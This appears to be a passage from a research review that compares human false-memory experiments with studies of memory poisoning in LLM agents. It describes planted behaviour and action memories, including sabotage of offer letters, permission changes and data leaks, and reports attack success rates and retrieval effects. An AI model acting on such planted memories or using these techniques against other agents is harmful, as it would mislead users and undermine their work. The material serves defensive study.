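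Gao and colleagues don't publish separate rates for the four types, so their results can't show whether preferences are easier to plant than facts. Other researchers could calculate the rates from the released cases and code, but the scoring method would complicate the comparison. A program compares the words of each answer with those of the expected true and planted answers, which works better for an altered web address than for an altered taste in writing. In a check on 800 answers, the program recognised all 193 that human raters agreed were planted, but it also counted 63 answers as planted that the raters found ambiguous.

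They do give rates by difficulty level, route and storage format:

| Comparison | Condition | Planted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty level | One record states the falsehood | 45.4% |
| | Several records imply it together | 51.7% |
| | One record applies only under a later condition | 76.7% |
| Route | The user's message | 60.6% |
| | A tool result | 63.8% |
| | Another agent | 63.9% |
| Storage format | Whole passages | 67.9% |
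| | Separate facts | 56.6% |
| | Original passages with notes and summaries | 63.1% |

The agents without defences stored every planted record automatically, so these percentages cover only retrieval and use. They would be lower for an agent that sometimes did not store the record.

The largest difference is between difficulty levels, which ranked in the same order in all ten models. Records that apply only under a condition may have succeeded so often because the model can follow both the planted exception and the true rule. The exception might concern a single monthly report, for example, and leave the usual rule in place for everything else. A record that flatly calls Dana an administrator, however, conflicts with one that calls her a read-only user. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the stronger effect of the invented pigeon in people. The cases at each level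 also differ in other ways, since the reviewers removed many direct falsehoods for being too obvious.

When several records together implied the falsehood, retrieval was the main limit on the planted rate. The agent normally retrieved three records per request, so it might find only some of those it needed. When Gao and colleagues let it retrieve more, the planted rate rose most steeply for these cases.

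The effect of storage format has a similar explanation. A system that stores whole passages returns a planted passage intact, while one that splits passages into separate facts may return only part of it. Storing separate facts had the lowest rate, 11 points below storing whole passages. Summaries gave less protection, perhaps because they were stored alongside the original text, so a falsehood could come back in several versions. The differences between routes were small, and the order was reversed for one model, GLM4-32B, where the user's message was the most effective route.

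### Memories that change opinions and memories that change actions

Pulipaka and colleagues report results by category, which Gao and colleagues do not. They paired 700 fabricated memories with documents from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, emails and program code. Of the 700 memories, 500 were behaviour memories, meant to influence what the assistant says, such as a claim that the user prefers a certain brand, distrusts an institution or has an illness. The other 200 were action memories, meant to influence what an agent does with files, messages or programs.

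The later stages used 200 of each kind, testing behaviour memories in conversations of three to six turns and action memories in a simulated workspace where the agent had a task and a set of files. The table gives the writing rates when the model managed its own memory. The use rates are for related sessions in which the memory was already in the context.

| Model | Behaviour memories written | Action memories written | Behaviour memories used | Action memories used |
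|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

All six models wrote fewer action memories than behaviour memories, with gaps ranging from 2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 58 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The result for DeepSeek V4-Pro is uncertain because Pulipaka and colleagues give its writing rate for behaviour memories as 82.2% in their discussion but 96.2% elsewhere. The lower figure would put it below the model's rate for action memories.

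The pattern did not hold once a memory was in the context. Four of the six models acted on action memories more often than behaviour memories influenced their conversations. Each rate comes from only 100 sessions, so gaps of a few points mean little, but GPT-5.4's rates of 42% and 83% are far apart. Many action memories look like ordinary job requirements, such as a rule about what a finished document must contain, so an agent that follows one appears to be doing what the user asked.

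The two use rates measure slightly different things. An action either follows the planted memory or doesn't, but a conversation can be slightly influenced by it. The judge, another language model, rated conversations from 1 to 4, and Pulipaka and colleagues counted anything above 1 as use. Most of the influence was more than a passing mention. Over all 200 conversations, related and unrelated, 21% of GPT-5.4's showed some influence and 16% showed a strong one. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were 45.5% and 38%.

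### Poor memory or refusal

Unlike a human witness, a model may well refuse to save a memory because it looks harmful, so a lower writing rate for action memories doesn't necessarily mean that models find them harder to remember. Several of Pulipaka and colleagues' results help separate these two explanations, although they did not set out to do so.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote action memories at a rate 58 points lower than behaviour memories, but once the memories were in its context, it used action memories at a rate only 9 points lower. Most of the gap was therefore specific to writing. If action memories were simply hard for the model to handle, the gap should have persisted when it used them.

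Three of the five models also refused openly more often in the action cases than in the behaviour cases. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed its own memory and wrote nothing, it openly refused in 42% of the behaviour cases and 61% of the action cases, often explaining that the document contained a hidden instruction. The share of open refusals rose from 3% to 15% for Kimi K2.6 and from 2% to 15% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 3–4% in both kinds of case. These figures probably miss some refusals, because in runs with a defence in place, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 sometimes recognised the planted instruction in their private reasoning and then answered the user's question without mentioning it.

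To prepare the later tests, the researchers asked each model outright to save the fabricated memories, which provides a more useful comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 93% of the behaviour memories and 56.5% of the action memories, so it rejected many action memories for their content alone. But it saved only 6.5% of the action memories when they came from a document. Compared with direct requests, placing the memories in a document reduced the share saved by about 31% for behaviour memories and 88% for action memories. Harmful content and a doubtful source together seem to have made the model much more cautious than harmful content alone.

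This comparison is rough, because the later tests used only some of the memories and a model can save a larger share from documents than when asked directly. GPT-5.4 saved 83% of behaviour memories and 81% of action memories on request, but 99.4% and 97.0% from documents. The researchers had searched for wording that would make models save things, and that wording apparently worked better than a direct request.

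Pulipaka and colleagues also tested the models with memory instructions and document formats modelled on other companies' products. GPT-5.5 wrote fewer planted memories under the Claude-style and Gemini-style set-ups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed fairly resistant to action memories even under looser instructions, and the researchers think this may come from its safety training. Overall, the evidence suggests that much of the gap between behaviour and action memories comes from refusal, at least in Claude. The theory of central and peripheral details in human memory does not cover refusal.

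### Products, politics and personal facts

Differences within the behaviour memories are smaller. When the six models managed their own memory, each saved invented personal facts, such as debts, illnesses or criminal convictions, less often than commercial claims. With all six combined, the rates were 32.0% for commercial claims, 30.9% for political ones and 27.5% for personal facts. These rates are far below those in the previous table because they include weaker attacks and runs with defences, so only the differences between categories are informative here.

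Those differences are not very stable. The gap between commercial claims and personal facts was about 1 point for GPT-5.5 and about 7 for GPT-5.4. When a separate memory manager wrote the memories and there were no defences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had its highest rate for personal facts, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had their lowest for political claims. Rules against storing sensitive data might explain why models save fewer claims about illnesses and debts, but GPT-5.5 had such a rule in its instructions and showed almost no gap.

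Personal facts had more influence once they were in the context. Over related and unrelated conversations together, the average use rate across the six models was:

- 41.5% for memories promoting a product or brand
- 40.0% for invented personal facts
- 35.7% for memories discrediting an opposing view
- 33.8% for memories attacking a competitor
- 28.0% for memories giving the user a political belief

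Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 20 of the 39 invented personal facts (51%), but its rate was much higher when the conversation was on a related subject. Only 20 of the 39 conversations were related, and it used a planted memory in just 2 of its 100 unrelated conversations overall, so it must have used the personal fact in at least 18 of the 20 related ones. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, models tend to treat an invented illness, religious practice or money problem as a firm requirement and rearrange the whole answer around it. A brand preference more often leads to a recommendation the user didn't ask for.

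An invented illness is thus somewhat harder to plant than a liking for a brand, but at least as likely to affect advice on a related subject. A designer who looked only at how often false memories are stored might give personal facts less protection when they may need more. An assistant could reasonably ask the user to confirm a newly recorded illness or debt, since people rarely acquire these and can easily say whether they are real.

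### Small preferences with serious effects

Among the action memories, those that looked like routine adjustments were the easiest to plant. Across all six models, again including runs with defences, the writing rates were 24.4% for sabotage of ordinary work, 23.7% for changes to systems and permissions, 20.0% for spreading harmful content to other people, 17.6% for leaking data and 17.3% for running openly malicious programs. The last figure is based on only ten different memories.

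The sabotage category consists largely of minor details, such as a changed limit, a shifted date or a missing warning. One fabricated memory recorded that the user preferred job offer letters without a clause on liability for protective equipment, supposedly to simplify the legal language. Another raised the number of failed logins that would trigger a security alarm. Both changes remove a protection but read like a choice of style or a technical setting.

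In the human experiments, a peripheral detail is minor because removing it would barely change the story. A record in an agent's memory can look minor and still have serious consequences. The order of the writing rates fits the idea that models accept unremarkable changes more easily, but the support is indirect because the categories also differ in how many outside addresses, commands and other warning signs they contain. A better test would be to plant two preferences matched in wording and length, one that drops a decorative paragraph and one that drops a safety warning. If models saved both equally often, their caution would depend on a memory's appearance rather than its effects.

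The same record can also be classified in different ways. Gao and colleagues might classify the offer-letter memory as a preference, while Pulipaka and colleagues count it as an attempt to change the agent's actions. A filter that is strict with instructions and lenient with preferences could accept it. A safer rule would be to judge each record by how it would change the agent's actions, and to ask the user before saving anything that removes a warning, a check or a limit.

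### Memories that turn up in unrelated tasks

A planted memory does more damage if it also affects unrelated work. Some of the same researchers had studied this problem with ordinary memories in an earlier test suite, PersistBench, and the later study took its harmless background memories from there.

Action memories affected unrelated tasks more often than behaviour memories did. When behaviour memories were in the context of an unrelated session, they influenced the answer in at most 6% of cases, and never for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Action memories affected 6–17% of unrelated tasks. A rule about how to finish documents can apply to almost any document, but a preference for a brand of fridge is seldom relevant to a spreadsheet task.

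Retrieval widened the difference. For unrelated tasks, a memory manager retrieved 13–19% of the action memories and 3–8% of the behaviour memories. The gap was far larger when the system always returned the five memories closest in meaning to the request, from a store of 40 to 60. It then returned 98–99% of the unrelated action memories and 3–6% of the unrelated behaviour memories. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to the similarity in meaning between requests to an agent and memories about how to carry out work. They had also reworded the planted memories to resemble likely requests.

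For GPT-5.4, an action memory already in the store would affect about 14% of unrelated tasks (0.98 × 0.14) under the search by meaning, and about 2% (0.13 × 0.14) with a model choosing the memories. These estimates assume that the agent is equally likely to use the memory whichever way it was retrieved. A search that must return five records will do so even when nothing in the store is relevant, so allowing it to return none would be a simple protection against such memories.

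## How well the true fact was known beforehand

Someone who clearly remembers a hammer is likely to object when a later account mentions a screwdriver. If the memory has faded, the same person may not notice the conflict. Psychologists call noticing such conflicts "discrepancy detection". If this is what protects people from misinformation, weak memories should be easier to distort than strong ones.

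### Noticing the conflict

*Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information* (Tousignant, Hall and Loftus, 1986) tested this idea in four experiments with 570 people. They saw slides of a man stealing a woman's wallet, then read an account of the theft one sentence at a time on a computer. In the first experiment, the account got seven details wrong for half of the 180 students. Those students later chose the false version 44% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. Among the misled students, slower readers were less likely to say they had seen a false detail in the slides. Reading speed made no reliable difference on a simpler choice between two answers.

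The next two experiments tested whether slow readers notice more errors. The account contained one error, which was that it described a red-haired woman as having black hair. Immediately after people read it, an experimenter asked whether anything in the account had differed from the slides. The hair was mentioned by 12% of the naturally slow readers and 2% of the fast ones. When the researchers told people how fast to read, 11% of the slow group and none of the fast group mentioned it. In the final experiment, 63% of those told to read slowly later chose the correct hair colour, compared with 48% of those told to read quickly.

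Noticing the error probably explains only part of that 15-point gain. Suppose that 11% of the slow readers noticed it and all answered correctly, while the rest did no better than the fast readers. Then

0.11 + 0.89 × 0.48 = 0.54

of the slow readers would have been right, a gain of 6 points. The remainder may come from people who noticed the conflict but didn't mention it, or from some other benefit of reading slowly.

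These experiments varied how carefully people read rather than how well they remembered. The evidence about fading memories comes from studies of delay, such as the 1978 experiment in which a misleading question did more harm just before the test than right after the slides. The original memory was older by then, but the false detail was also fresher at the test, so either could explain the difference. Stille and colleagues conclude from earlier research that misinformation has the strongest effect when it comes long after the event and shortly before the test. Tousignant and colleagues found that a gap of 20 minutes made no difference, and thought they should have waited a couple of days.

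False details also fade, which may be why the misinformation effect Shah and Knott found for pictures of a cemetery and a restaurant was gone after a week. The effect lasted for the picture of an assault, perhaps because upsetting material stays in memory longer.

Refreshing a memory doesn't always protect it, either. In *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility*, people who took a memory test before reading a misleading account were more misled than people who hadn't, when the final test followed immediately. Earlier experiments had found that such a test makes people spend longer on the sentences containing the critical details. Slow reading helped people notice errors in the wallet experiments, but it can also help them learn the false version. *Telling a good story* argues that earlier recall makes people more suggestible to a false narrative but less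 suggestible to false details in questions.

### Knowing better and still believing

General knowledge gives even less reliable protection when a false statement is repeated. People judge repeated statements to be truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that this happens even with statements people know to be false, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, contrary to what researchers had assumed.

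They compared two explanations of how people judge a statement. In one, people search their knowledge first and rely on how easily the statement reads only if they find nothing. In the other, the feeling of ease comes first, and people who rely on it never consult what they know. Let K be the chance of finding the relevant knowledge, F the chance of relying on ease, and G the chance of guessing "true" when neither settles the matter. The chance of accepting a false statement is then

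knowledge first: (1 − K) × (F + (1 − F) × G)

ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

In an invented example, K = 0.8, G = 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. Acceptance then rises from 11% to 13% if knowledge comes first, but from 19% to 37% if ease comes first, even though people know the answer just as well as before. The ease-first explanation fitted the data better.

Participants judged general statements rather than remembering an event, so this is not the misinformation effect. *The illusory truth effect*, a review by Udry and Barber (2024), also reports that repetition increases belief in claims that contradict what people know. However, as Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) put it in their title, *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*.

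### Facts the model learned in training

An agent can know the true version of a fact from the model's weights or from a correct record in its memory store. Unlike a witness's memory, neither fades over time. But the agent can detect a conflict only if the true version is available when it encounters the false one, and how the true version becomes available depends on its source.

The multiple-choice study by Sakib and Das concerns facts of the first kind. Its questions covered machine learning, cybersecurity and computer networking. False memories changed 7.8% of the answers, but that average conceals large differences between models. The published percentages imply the following counts, with 266 questions for each model:

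| Model | Wrong answers with clean memory | Answers that changed with false memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 (1.1%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 (1.9%) | 5 (1.9%) |
| Gemma2-9B | 21 (7.9%) | 20 (7.5%) |
| Phi3-14B | 45 (16.9%) | 57 (21.4%) |

The models that knew the subjects best changed the fewest answers, as the human prediction suggests. But knowing the answer didn't fully protect them. Phi3-14B got only 6 of the 110 machine-learning questions wrong with a clean memory, but changed 19 answers when the memory was false, so at least 13 of the changed answers had been correct. One or two of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

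The comparison between models is indirect evidence, because better-informed models may also be harder to influence for other reasons. In a separate test, Sakib and Das responded to the agent's first answer with feedback favouring option C, whatever the question. This raised the share of C answers by at most 4 percentage points for the two GPT models, but by up to 11 for Gemma2-9B and 12 for Phi3-14B. The weaker models may have switched to C more often because their knowledge of the answers was less reliable, or because feedback influences them more in general. Comparing questions that the same model answers reliably with ones it answers unreliably would better separate the two explanations.

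### Facts that training cannot supply

All of those questions were about public knowledge. For private facts, such as Dana's access to the customer database, the user's preferred airline or an allergy, the model's weights contain nothing that could contradict a false claim.

Fabricated memories about users had much more influence in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, but this difference can't be attributed to privacy. The two studies used different models, and Pulipaka and colleagues counted any influence on a conversation, not just changed answers. Many of the fabricated memories also had no true counterpart in the store, so there was no conflict to notice.

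In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), game-playing agents kept memory files about the game world. One agent's file falsely stated that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that the agent should throw them instead. This agent was among the weakest tower builders in its group, and its towers grew taller when the researchers erased the statement. Nobody had planted the falsehood, but it resembles a planted private fact because the agent acted on a claim about its own surroundings that its training did not correct.

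Agents can sometimes check private facts. The agent could have tried placing more blocks, just as an agent with the right permissions can look up Dana's access. But an agent has to initiate such a check, whereas it can detect an error about a familiar public fact without looking anything up.

### Correct records already in the store

Training helps protect an agent's knowledge of public facts from misinformation, but for private facts that protection has to come from the memory store. Human research gives some reason to expect that the store can provide it, because people find it harder to replace associations they have learned repeatedly. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) argues that an agent, too, should change a well-supported memory less readily than a poorly supported one.

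Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested an agent that answers questions about hospital patients by writing database queries. The agent uses earlier questions and their solutions as examples, and all of the hospital's staff share this memory. An attacker used ordinary requests to try to make the agent confuse one patient's records with another's. The researchers tried 50 wordings of the false claim, then asked an innocent question about the first patient's last stay in intensive care.

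When the store was otherwise empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then started with six correct records, two about the patient and four about other health questions. Success fell to about 7% and zero. It rose again when the agent retrieved more records for each question:

| Correct records at the start | Records retrieved, at most | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
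|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the correct records appear to have helped at two stages. Sunil and colleagues also report how often the planted material reached the model. Dividing the success rate by that figure gives a rough rate of use:

- with no correct records, the material always reached the model, which acted on it 62% of the time
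- with six correct records and three retrieved, it got through 26% of the time, and the model acted on it in about 23% of those cases (6/26)
- with ten retrieved, it always got through, and the model acted on it 38% of the time

Crowding at the retrieval stage therefore explains much of the protection, but not all of it. Even when the model received the planted material every time, correct examples beside it reduced the attack's success rate from 62% to 38%. Llama-3.1-8B seems to have been protected more by these correct examples than by crowding. The planted material got into its memory in nearly every run, but Sunil and colleagues think the model followed the pattern of the correct examples instead.

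The crowding depended on the agent's search method, which chose the records whose text differed from the new question by the fewest characters. A planted record that named both patients was a worse match than a correct one that named only the first. For the same reason, raising the number of planted requests from two to four made little difference. A search by meaning might rank the records differently, and an attacker who knew the search method could write records that matched the question more closely.

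The experiment covered one pair of patients and one question. The correct records were worked examples that used the right patient's number for other questions, and they didn't state the answer to this one. The result shows that related, correct experience can protect an agent, but it doesn't directly show that a true record defeats a false one. The researchers also didn't test a store with six irrelevant records for comparison, so some of the protection may have come from having more records of any kind.

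### Right answers that lose to a remembered rule

According to *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, people who can tell the true and false versions apart are less susceptible to misinformation but not immune. The assumption behind discrepancy detection, that people who notice a conflict will reject the false version, is therefore only partly true. Agents also sometimes work out the right answer and then give the wrong one.

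Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, gave a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, a memory of solved arithmetic problems in which a certain phrase always appeared with a certain operation. A new problem changed either the phrase or the operation. In one case, every remembered problem that mentioned Tuesday had involved doubling a total. The new problem mentioned Tuesday but included an instruction not to double. The model answered 122, although it also identified 61 as the correct answer in its response. In another case, it correctly calculated a travel time of 8 minutes, but then worked out the minutes left, as in the remembered problems, and answered 17. In a third, it reached the correct answer of 10 but then multiplied it by 12, giving 120.

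The remembered solutions were all correct, and nobody had planted a false rule. The model had generalised too far from valid examples. These are single cases from a small model, so they can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a model can still answer wrongly with the right answer in view. In another case, the model answered a question correctly with up to eight remembered examples but applied the wrong rule with twelve, which suggests that more examples can make the problem worse.

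Larger agents can behave similarly with preferences and facts. *MemSyco-Bench* describes an agent that acknowledged that one option, Boreal, had better numbers but still recommended Atlas, which its memory favoured. Another acknowledged that an attribution to Einstein might be wrong but still presented him as the main candidate.

A model's knowledge from training can also be out of date. Tran and colleagues gave a model a memory of correct code for a particular version of a software library. On one new task, the model reverted to a function that the library no longer contained, presumably because it had seen that function in training. It was about as confident in that answer (0.964) as when it followed its memory correctly (0.959). Knowledge from training can therefore keep a model from accepting true updates as well as planted falsehoods, and a rule that the model should always trust its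 training over its memory would block both.

### Are facts known only from memory most at risk?

Planted facts may succeed most often when the truth is in neither the model's weights nor the agent's memory store. Well-informed models rarely changed their answers to questions about public facts, and an attack on patient data succeeded much less often when the store contained correct records. But none of these studies compared public and private facts in the same agent, so the greater risk to private facts is an inference.

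Measuring vulnerability by accuracy alone could give the opposite result. An agent that has never learned Dana's access level will guess or say it doesn't know. Its accuracy is already low, so a planted falsehood can't lower it much, even though the agent may now confidently tell the user that Dana is an administrator. This is another reason to count how often the agent gives the planted answer.

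Researchers could test the inference with 40 public facts that the model reliably knows and 40 invented facts about fictional colleagues. They would store a correct record for half of each kind, then plant false versions of half the facts in each of the four groups. If the inference is right, planted answers should increase most for the invented facts without a correct record. A correct record should also help more with invented facts than with public ones, which the model can check against its training. The false versions would have to be equally believable, since a model may accept a false access level more readily than a false capital city just because the access level sounds more plausible.

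Until someone runs such a test, it seems sensible to record important private facts early, from a reliable source, and to retrieve the existing record whenever a new claim concerns the same person or setting. If the agent already has a note that Dana's access is read-only, it can at least notice the conflict when a document calls her an administrator.

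## How plausible the false detail is

Plausibility is how well a false detail fits what a person or model already believes. If Dana works with databases, it is plausible that she is an administrator, because many people who do that work are. The claim that she is 190 years old is so implausible that an agent can reject it without a record of her birthday. Based on research on humans, plausible falsehoods should be easier to plant.

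How plausible a statement is doesn't determine whether it is true, familiar or harmful. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied false versions of news events that took place after a language model's training, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The real events were surprising, so the false versions, in which they never happened, tended to look more plausible. A statement can also be familiar but implausible, like the idea that the Moon is made of cheese. A false note that Dana is an administrator is plausible but dangerous, and would do more damage than an implausible one that she keeps a penguin.

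### Childhood events that never happened

The best-known experiments on plausibility planted whole events rather than details. In *Planting False Childhood Memories*, Pezdek, Finger and Hodge (1997) read 22 Jewish and 29 Catholic high school students descriptions of three true events from when they were eight and two false ones, a Jewish ritual and a Catholic ritual. Seven Catholics and three Jews remembered only the false event from their own religion, one Catholic remembered only the Jewish ritual, and two students remembered both. In total, 12 of the 51 students (24%) remembered the false event from their own religion, and 3 (6%) remembered the one from the other religion.

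In a second experiment, 20 people each read one true and two false events to a younger sibling or close relative. Three of the relatives remembered being lost in a shopping mall, and none remembered having an enema. This is weaker evidence, because all three false memories would have been about the mall one time in eight even if both events had been equally easy to plant. In *Planting false childhood memories in children*, Pezdek and Hodge (1999) found support for the same prediction in 39 children aged 5 to 12.

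There are two main explanations. One is that existing knowledge provides material for the false memory. For example, a Catholic student knows how a Catholic ritual goes and can picture taking part. The other is that people reject a suggestion when they notice that it conflicts with their beliefs, and a plausible suggestion doesn't conflict with them. This resembles discrepancy detection, except that people compare the suggestion with their general knowledge instead of a specific memory. People can miss a conflict even when they know the relevant fact. Marsh and Yang (2017) give the example of asking how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer the question although they know that the ark was Noah's, because Moses is similar enough to Noah. People are less likely to accept more blatant errors.

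Hart and Schooler (2006), in *Increasing Belief in the Experience of an Invasive Procedure That Never Happened*, tested the two explanations separately. Their 112 students read an exaggerated claim that enemas had been common when they were children, an accurate description of the procedure, both, or neither. Of those who read the claim, 24% became more confident that they had had an enema, compared with 8% of the others. Reading the description made no difference. This favours the explanation based on conflict, although some students may already have known what an enema involves.

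The same researchers also found that plausibility affected belief more than memory. In their second experiment, with 70 students, reading that enemas were common affected confidence, as before, but not how much the students said they remembered. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*, describes a newer experiment with a similar result, in which Mara Moldoveanu and colleagues suggested false childhood events to 103 people. When they suggested that the event had happened once, 52% came to believe that they had lost a toy, and 10% that they had almost drowned in the ocean. Before participants tried to imagine the events, false memories did not differ reliably with plausibility. The gap in belief may also exist because people expect to remember almost drowning and can treat the lack of a memory as evidence that it did not happen.

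Plausibility can also affect answers through guessing. In *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* (Ford and Nadarevic, 2025), people studied statements labelled true or false. When they could not remember a label, they tended to guess that a plausible statement had been true. But they remembered the labels better when a plausible statement was labelled false or an implausible one was labelled true.

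### Small and large errors in a document

A language model must also choose between two answers when a document contradicts what it learned in training. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured how the size of an error affects that choice. They asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, first without any document. Then they gave each model a document with the answer altered by varying amounts. For example, they multiplied doses by between 0.1 and 10 and moved years by up to a century. They altered names at three levels of absurdity, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

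GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document when asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for treating agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg. The model switched to 45 mg when a document gave that figure, but stayed with 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Across all the subjects, models adopted the document's answer less often the further it was from the truth. They also adopted it less often when they were more confident in their own answer. For every 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

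The models still adopted many errors. When its own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time. Claude Opus, the most resistant of the six, did so 31% of the time. These models are more than two years old.

A false answer's distance from the reference answer is only a rough measure of its plausibility. In one published example, the reference answer for the Olympic 10,000-metre speed skating record is about 49 seconds, apparently because the minutes are missing. GPT-4o accepted a document that gave ten times that, just over eight minutes. This counts as an extreme error in the study, but it was the most realistic of the times given, since real skaters need more than 12 minutes.

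A simple rule of probability would produce both of the main findings. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the document's answer before reading it, and q the probability that it gives to its own. Let L be the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times likelier the document is to contain its answer if that answer is right than if the model's own is. Then the odds in favour of the document's answer over the model's own are

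odds = (p / q) × L

Suppose q = 0.8 and L = 20. A plausible alternative with p = 0.1 has odds of 2.5, or a 71% chance of being right. An implausible one with p = 0.001 has odds of 0.025, or a 2% chance. Halving q doubles the odds, so an unsure model should follow the document more often. Nothing shows that models actually calculate this, but the rule implies that plausibility should matter less as the evidence gets stronger. With L = 20,000, even the implausible alternative has a 96% chance, compared with almost 100% for the plausible one.

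### The same pattern in newer models

*When to Trust Context* (2025), a study of debates between models, tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on questions from ClashEval. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) retested the plausibility finding more closely in *Task Matters*. They identified facts that each model stated consistently, then gave the model passages that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model believed that a boulder from an asteroid had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage would attribute them to Mars's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party.

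In one task, the researchers told the models to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 got 89.2% right when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage was absurd, and only 33.7% when the passage was plausible but contradicted it. A plausible contradiction therefore lowered accuracy by about 56 percentage points, and an absurd one by about 17. The comparison is imperfect because the plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, while a language model rewrote passages to make the absurd ones. Answers also counted as "right" if they matched the model's earlier belief, so a "wrong" answer was not always a factual error.

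Plausibility also matters when a falsehood is trained into a model's weights. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B separately on each of 24 false facts, using 40,000 invented supporting documents per fact. The models usually came to believe plausible falsehoods, such as a golfer turning down a move to a new league, and kept believing them when challenged. Belief in blatant falsehoods was fragile. A model trained to believe in a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

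On most tests, the probability that the model assigned to the false answer before training accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between facts. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility predicted success less well. Slocum and colleagues also tried putting the false facts in the model's instructions instead of training it on them, which is closer to reading a memory record. The model used all but the most blatantly false facts in practical tasks, but it often abandoned them when challenged.

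### Altered details in an agent's memory

The studies described so far did not involve a memory store. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, tested one to examine a theory that dreams help the brain by replaying experience in distorted form. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation and rewrote its memory each night from the day's transcript. Before each rewrite, Zou altered between 5% and 40% of the messages. In some runs, the alterations were changed details, such as "cherries" instead of "peaches", and messages copied from earlier days. In other runs, they were passages and single words from *Moby-Dick*.

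When 40% of messages were altered, the agent later answered 60% of questions correctly if the alterations were changed details and 76% if they were random text, the same score as with an unaltered transcript. Zou checked the memory from only one random-text run, and it contained 112 notes marking content as corrupted and no text from *Moby-Dick*. The memory from the corresponding changed-details run contained one such note, although the agent's instructions for rewriting were the same in both runs and did not mention corruption.

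The agent often stored a wrong detail even when it could have found the right one. For some questions, several messages contained the answer and Zou had left at least one of them intact. The agent answered 79% of these questions correctly when the altered messages held random text, but only 40% when they held changed details. It answered 75% correctly with an unaltered transcript, so the changed details lowered its accuracy by about 35 points. The unaltered run serves as a control, which makes this close to a direct test of the misinformation effect in an agent.

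The experiment tests plausibility less directly, because it compares plausible falsehoods with text that obviously does not belong, such as a passage about whaling that makes no claim about the user. A better test would compare plausible falsehoods with absurd ones, for example by changing a cat's age from 4 to 6 in one run and from 4 to 140 in another. Zou also tested only one model on three sets of conversations, and the counts of notes come from single runs.

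Another part of the experiment found no false memories. People who study a list such as "bed, rest, dream" often remember "sleep", which was not on it. In a 1995 study, they accepted the missing word about as often as the real ones. Zou gave the agent new lists like this, and it never said that it had seen the missing word. Zou's explanation is that an agent cannot read back a word that was never written to its memory. People can apparently form a false memory of a plausible detail that nobody mentioned, whereas this agent needed somebody to supply the false detail. An agent that stored only a summary, such as "a list of words about sleep", might do worse, but Zou's agent was storing exact words, since it recalled nearly all of an ordered list in a separate test.

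### Absurd claims with good evidence

Other studies suggest that an absurd claim can succeed if it comes with convincing evidence. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, started with 203 questions about medical treatments and the clinical trials that answered them. They replaced the treatment throughout the question and the trial reports with one of four things:

- a made-up word
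- a different real treatment
- an ordinary object, such as a bowling ball
- a dangerous substance, such as mustard gas

Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then said whether the treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome, or answered "uncertain". Without the trial reports, they chose "uncertain" more often for the replacements than for the original treatments. With the reports, they answered much as they had about the originals, and they answered similarly whether the replacement was an object, a poison, a made-up word or a real medicine. When the researchers told them to be sceptical, no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers rose by 13 percentage points or more.

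In their reasoning, the models sometimes flagged a problem. One flagged a trial because the treatment was cocaine. But another inferred that a "SIM card" must be some kind of flat, absorbable material, and a third calculated the result for the "ladder" group without comment.

The questions asked what followed from the studies provided, so the models could have reported the findings correctly without believing that a ladder could treat anyone. The original answer to 46% of the questions was also "no difference", which is a sensible answer for a bowling ball compared with a placebo. Separate results for trials in which the absurd treatment appeared to work would be more informative. Mo and colleagues object that the answers were confident and came without warnings, though they do not argue that models should always reject such evidence.

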